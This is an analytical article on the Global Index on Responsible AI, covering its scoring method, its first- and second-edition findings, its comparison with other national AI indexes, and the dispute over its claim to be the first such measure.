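In each area, researchers looked for three kinds of evidence, called pillars. Government frameworks are laws, policies, strategies and guidelines. Government actions are steps to carry out those frameworks, or initiatives that a government runs without a framework. The third pillar covers the work of universities, civil society and companies. Three pillars in 19 areas make 57 indicators. Researchers counted only evidence from between November 2021 and November 2023.

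To calculate a country's score, the team rated every area from 0 to 100 on each pillar and averaged the 19 ratings. It then multiplied each pillar's average by the coefficients for institutions and freedoms, and combined the three results. Adams and colleagues did not print the weights in their report, but the published scores fit this formula:

Score = 0.4 × frameworks + 0.4 × government actions + 0.2 × non-state actors

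Georgia's adjusted pillar scores were 28.30, 7.93 and 16.69. The formula gives 11.32 + 3.17 + 3.34 = 17.83, Georgia's published score, which ranked it 60th.

IDFI's *Global Index on Responsible AI and Georgia's Results* (2024) explains Georgia's result. The country had no national AI policy and very few government initiatives. Its frameworks score came largely from a data protection law that lets people contest automated decisions and a National Bank order on the risks of AI and statistical models. The order touched on five of the nine governance areas, although it applied only to the financial sector.

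IDFI also reported Georgia's scores by dimension as 17.20 for human rights, 11.03 for governance and 20.60 for capacities, and attributed the low governance score to the missing national policy. The governance and capacities labels appear to be swapped. Weighting each dimension by its number of areas gives a total of 14.81 with IDFI's labels and 17.84 with those two reversed. The second total matches the published score apart from rounding, and the same check works for the Netherlands. The 11.03 that IDFI attributed to the missing policy was therefore probably Georgia's score for capacities, its weakest dimension.

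A country can also rank fairly high with little help from its government. South Africa ranked 42nd with 27.61 points, about half of them from non-state actors. Its score for government frameworks was only 3.26.

### What the first edition found

The Netherlands came first with 86.16 points, followed by Germany, Ireland, the United Kingdom and the United States. About two-thirds of countries scored 25 or less, and the average of all 138 published scores is just under 20.

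National AI strategies were the most common kind of framework, and 39% of countries had one. Adams and colleagues concluded that a strategy alone does little to make AI responsible, because most strategies were not enforceable and few included a broad range of protections. Of the 34 countries scoring between 25 and 50, 79% had a strategy. Frameworks provided for impact assessments in only 43 of the 138 countries and for redress in 35, and they covered public procurement of AI in 24. Frameworks on labour protection existed in 33 countries, but only seven of these were enforceable laws.

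Gender equality was among the weakest areas for governments but not for non-state actors, which were working on it in 67 countries. Governments had a framework for it in 24 countries and had taken some action in 37.

The lowest scores carry very little information. Nine countries, from Honduras at 0.75 to South Sudan at 0.47, appear to have earned points only for government action on capacities. Those points probably came from adopting UNESCO's Recommendation, which counted as international cooperation. If so, all nine had done the same thing, and their order probably depended on the coefficients.

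### The other measures

Several organisations were already comparing countries on AI, but most did not focus on governance alone. Puerta Pereira (2025) reviewed nine such indexes in *The State Of The Art of Existing AI Indexes* and separated those about developing and adopting AI from those about governing it. Only the Global Index on Responsible AI and the AI and Democratic Values Index, produced by the US-based Center for AI and Digital Policy, fell wholly into the governance group.

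| Measure | What it measures | Countries | Who collects the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Index on Responsible AI | Frameworks, government actions and non-state work on responsible AI | 138 | One researcher per country, checked by hubs and a central team |
| Government AI Readiness Index | Governments' readiness to use AI in public services | 188 | Oxford Insights, a British consultancy, largely from existing data |
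| Global AI Index | Investment, innovation and implementation | 83 | Tortoise Media, a British news company |
| Stanford AI Index | Trends in research, the economy, policy and public opinion | 127, without an overall ranking | Stanford University, from many datasets |
| AI Preparedness Index | Digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation | 174 | The International Monetary Fund (IMF), from eight institutions |
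| UNESCO Readiness Assessment | Laws, institutions and capacity for ethical AI | One at a time, without a ranking | National governments and experts, with UNESCO |
| AI and Democratic Values Index | AI policy judged by human rights and democratic values | 80 in 2025 | Center for AI and Digital Policy, with over 500 experts |

The indexes' indicators differ even more than their titles. The IMF's index includes telephone lines and postal reliability because it measures how well an economy could absorb AI. Stanford's *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (2024), a companion to its annual report, ranks 36 countries and lets users change the weights. Puerta Pereira lists its indicators for responsible AI as the numbers of papers on the subject submitted to six academic conferences, so a country could score well on them without giving people any legal protection.

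UNESCO's assessment is the closest in subject to the index, but it is meant to help a government find the gaps in its own policies. The two projects also share staff, as UNESCO appointed a team from the Global Center on AI Governance to lead assessments in nine African countries, including Kenya and South Africa. The Center's assessments did not raise those governments' scores in the first edition, which gave credit for supporting UNESCO's tools, because they came after its data period. The second edition has no indicator for international cooperation.

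### Three countries in two rankings

The United States, China and Singapore took the first three places in Tortoise's 2024 ranking. They were much further apart in the Global Index on Responsible AI:

| Country | Tortoise rank | Index rank | Frameworks | Government actions | Non-state actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 5 | 62.41 | 79.19 | 80.87 |
| China | 2 | 32 | 22.11 | 54.07 | 24.16 |
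| Singapore | 3 | 11 | 43.70 | 70.68 | 40.09 |

Tortoise's index gives points for supercomputers, chips, large AI models and private investment, which the Global Index on Responsible AI does not score. Tortoise also combines a country's total capacity with its capacity relative to population or economy, so both a large economy such as China and a small, specialised one such as Singapore can reach the top.

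Singapore did best in the index on government actions. In June 2023 it announced the AI Verify Foundation, which develops open-source tools for testing AI systems, and Adams and colleagues singled this out as good practice.

China scored only 22 for frameworks, although it introduced binding rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI during the study period. Those rules may have covered few of the 19 areas. The coefficients also lower the scores of countries with weak protection for free expression and association. Because the published figures already include that adjustment, readers cannot tell how much of China's low score comes from its AI policy and how much from its political system.

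### Was it the first?

Adams and colleagues presented the index as the first tool to measure countries worldwide against "globally-relevant benchmarks for responsible AI". The Center repeated the claim in its press release of 19 June 2024, and IDFI repeated it six days later.

The AI and Democratic Values Index has a strong claim to have come before the Global Index on Responsible AI, whose first edition appeared in 2024. The Center for AI and Digital Policy's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* dates its "first worldwide assessment of AI policies and practices" to 2021. That assessment rated and ranked 30 countries on 12 metrics. The next edition covered 50 countries, with help from more than 100 experts.

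The content overlaps as well. According to Puerta Pereira, the 12 metrics in the 2025 edition include whether a country implements the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and UNESCO's Recommendation, has an independent body to oversee AI, lets the public take part in AI policy, and gives people a legal right to algorithmic transparency. For each metric, a country gets one point for "yes", half a point for "partly" and nothing for "no".

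The unqualified claim to be first is wrong, because the older index judged countries on several continents by common standards for rights-respecting AI more than three years before the first edition appeared. One could object that 30 countries are not "the world", or that a dozen broad questions are not benchmarks in the sense Adams and colleagues intended, but neither objection is convincing.

A claim about scale is much easier to defend. The first edition covered 138 countries, 41 of them in Africa, and included 1,862 questions about each. The Global Center on AI Governance moved towards this narrower claim in its first annual report, which describes the index as the first "comprehensive" framework of its kind.

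The IMF's *Responsible AI Readiness Index*, presented at its 2024 statistical forum, described a measure with similar aims that scored 175 countries on 40 criteria, using a framework from the consultancy Access Partnership. It covered more countries than the Global Index but used fewer indicators.

### Criticism and a correction

One of Puerta Pereira's two criticisms of the first edition is that it measures stated commitments and policies instead of how countries deploy AI. This is fair, and Adams and colleagues had already acknowledged the limit. They used government actions and the coefficients as substitutes for direct evidence of results. These substitutes can show that a government is active or that its courts are sound, but not that a particular AI rule has prevented harm.

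The other criticism, that scores depend on "available self-reported data", is only partly right. Independent researchers, not governments, completed the survey, and they had to find evidence for their answers. But much of that evidence came from documents governments had written, so researchers had more to find in countries that published many policies.

Justin Vaïsse of the Paris Peace Forum, who had once created an index himself, wrote in his foreword to the first edition that all methods for building indexes have more in common with a sausage factory than with a scientific protocol, though he thought this one was solid.

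The second edition of the Index partly answers Puerta Pereira's first objection by separating the existence of a framework from its implementation. The signs of implementation it covers include budgets, oversight bodies and monitoring. The Center has not published a point-by-point reply to Puerta Pereira.

The report also contained an inaccurate map, an error unrelated to the scoring, beside a box on good practice that described Palestine's work on a draft Arab charter for AI ethics. The Global Center on AI Governance apologised in its *Statement Regarding Mapping Error in Global Index on Responsible AI* (2024), dated 22 July, where it called the mistake "purely technical in nature" and promised a revised version. The Spanish edition leaves out the box and keeps only the example from Singapore that had appeared with it. Palestine remains in the ranking, in 46th place, with a note that the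 data came from the West Bank and not from Gaza.

### Who has used it

Other index-makers have reused the data, including Oxford Insights and the Latin American AI Index, which covers 19 countries. This is a good sign of practical value, though the Latin American index is a less independent example because it was one of the first edition's collaborating organisations. Kumar and colleagues also used the data in an academic study.

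National AI strategies also cite the index, though a citation does not show that it changed a government's position. The East-West Management Institute, a partner in both editions, makes a stronger claim. It credits the first edition with informing AI policy in Kenya and Colombia, but does not identify the policies or describe the influence.

The broader figures come from the Global Center on AI Governance itself. Its first annual report listed citations by the UN's advisory body on AI, UNESCO and the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental group. It also listed a report from a meeting that the Center had helped to hold with Britain's foreign ministry and Google, which is weaker evidence of outside interest. A year later, the Center counted 97 independent sources that had cited its work. That total covers everything the Center publishes, not just the index, so it cannot show how widely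 people use the index.

### The second edition

Adams and colleagues had planned to publish the second edition in early 2025. It appeared in July 2026 and covers November 2023 to September 2025, almost two years instead of the planned one year. The Global Center on AI Governance based it on more than 68,000 data points from 135 countries, with one local expert in each. The Center had reported over 100,000 data points a few months earlier, so it may have changed how it counted them or removed some during checking.

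The framework changed almost completely. The new pillars are AI policy, which combines frameworks with their implementation; civil society engagement; and enabling conditions. The original three dimensions were replaced by five: trust and safety, labour and skills, inclusion and diversity, ethics and sustainability, and the use of AI in public services.

Norway came first with 74.66 points, ahead of Italy and Ireland. The average score was about 35 out of 100, with 55 in the Global North and 27 in the Global South. Africa had the lowest regional average, at 22.

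The new data on implementation are the most useful addition. Where a country had an active framework on a topic, researchers found evidence of implementation in only 55% of cases, and in 45% of cases in the Global South. AI use in public services was the weakest dimension. While 58% of countries had some framework on transparency in AI, only 18% required public bodies to disclose their own algorithmic systems. Researchers also found credible evidence that governments had misused AI in 35 countries.

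Seventy-two countries had frameworks on retraining workers, but only 39 had any on labour protection. The first edition had also found that efforts to improve workers' skills were ahead of protection for those whose jobs AI might displace.

### Comparing the two editions

The average score rose from about 20 to 35, but the two figures are not comparable because the team changed the pillars, the topics and the set of countries. A country with hardly any AI policy can also earn points under the pillar for enabling conditions, which would raise scores at the bottom even if nothing else had changed.

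Individual countries' scores and ranks changed too much between editions for policy alone to be a safe explanation. Kyrgyzstan went from 7.40 points and 79th place to 51.64 points, the second-highest score in Asia. Nigeria rose from 80th place to 38th, according to Media Rights Agenda's *Global AI Governance Report Highlights Nigeria’s Progress*. Among the top scorers, the Netherlands fell from 86.16 to 69.58 and the United States from 72.81 to 53.34. Some of the American decline may be real, since President Trump revoked Joe Biden's main executive order on AI in January 2025, but the scores do not separate that from the change of method. Norway was not in the 2024 ranking, so its first place does not show whether it improved.

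AI4D had described the second edition as a way to track gaps over time. In its release, the Global Center on AI Governance does this by comparing how many topics each country's frameworks cover, rather than overall scores. This is the better comparison, provided that the Center matched the topics and countries in both editions. The average rose from 2.5 topics to 4.7 in the Global South and from 8.2 to 11.1 in the North. Coverage grew faster in the South in percentage terms, but the gap between the two groups widened from 5.7 topics to 6.4.
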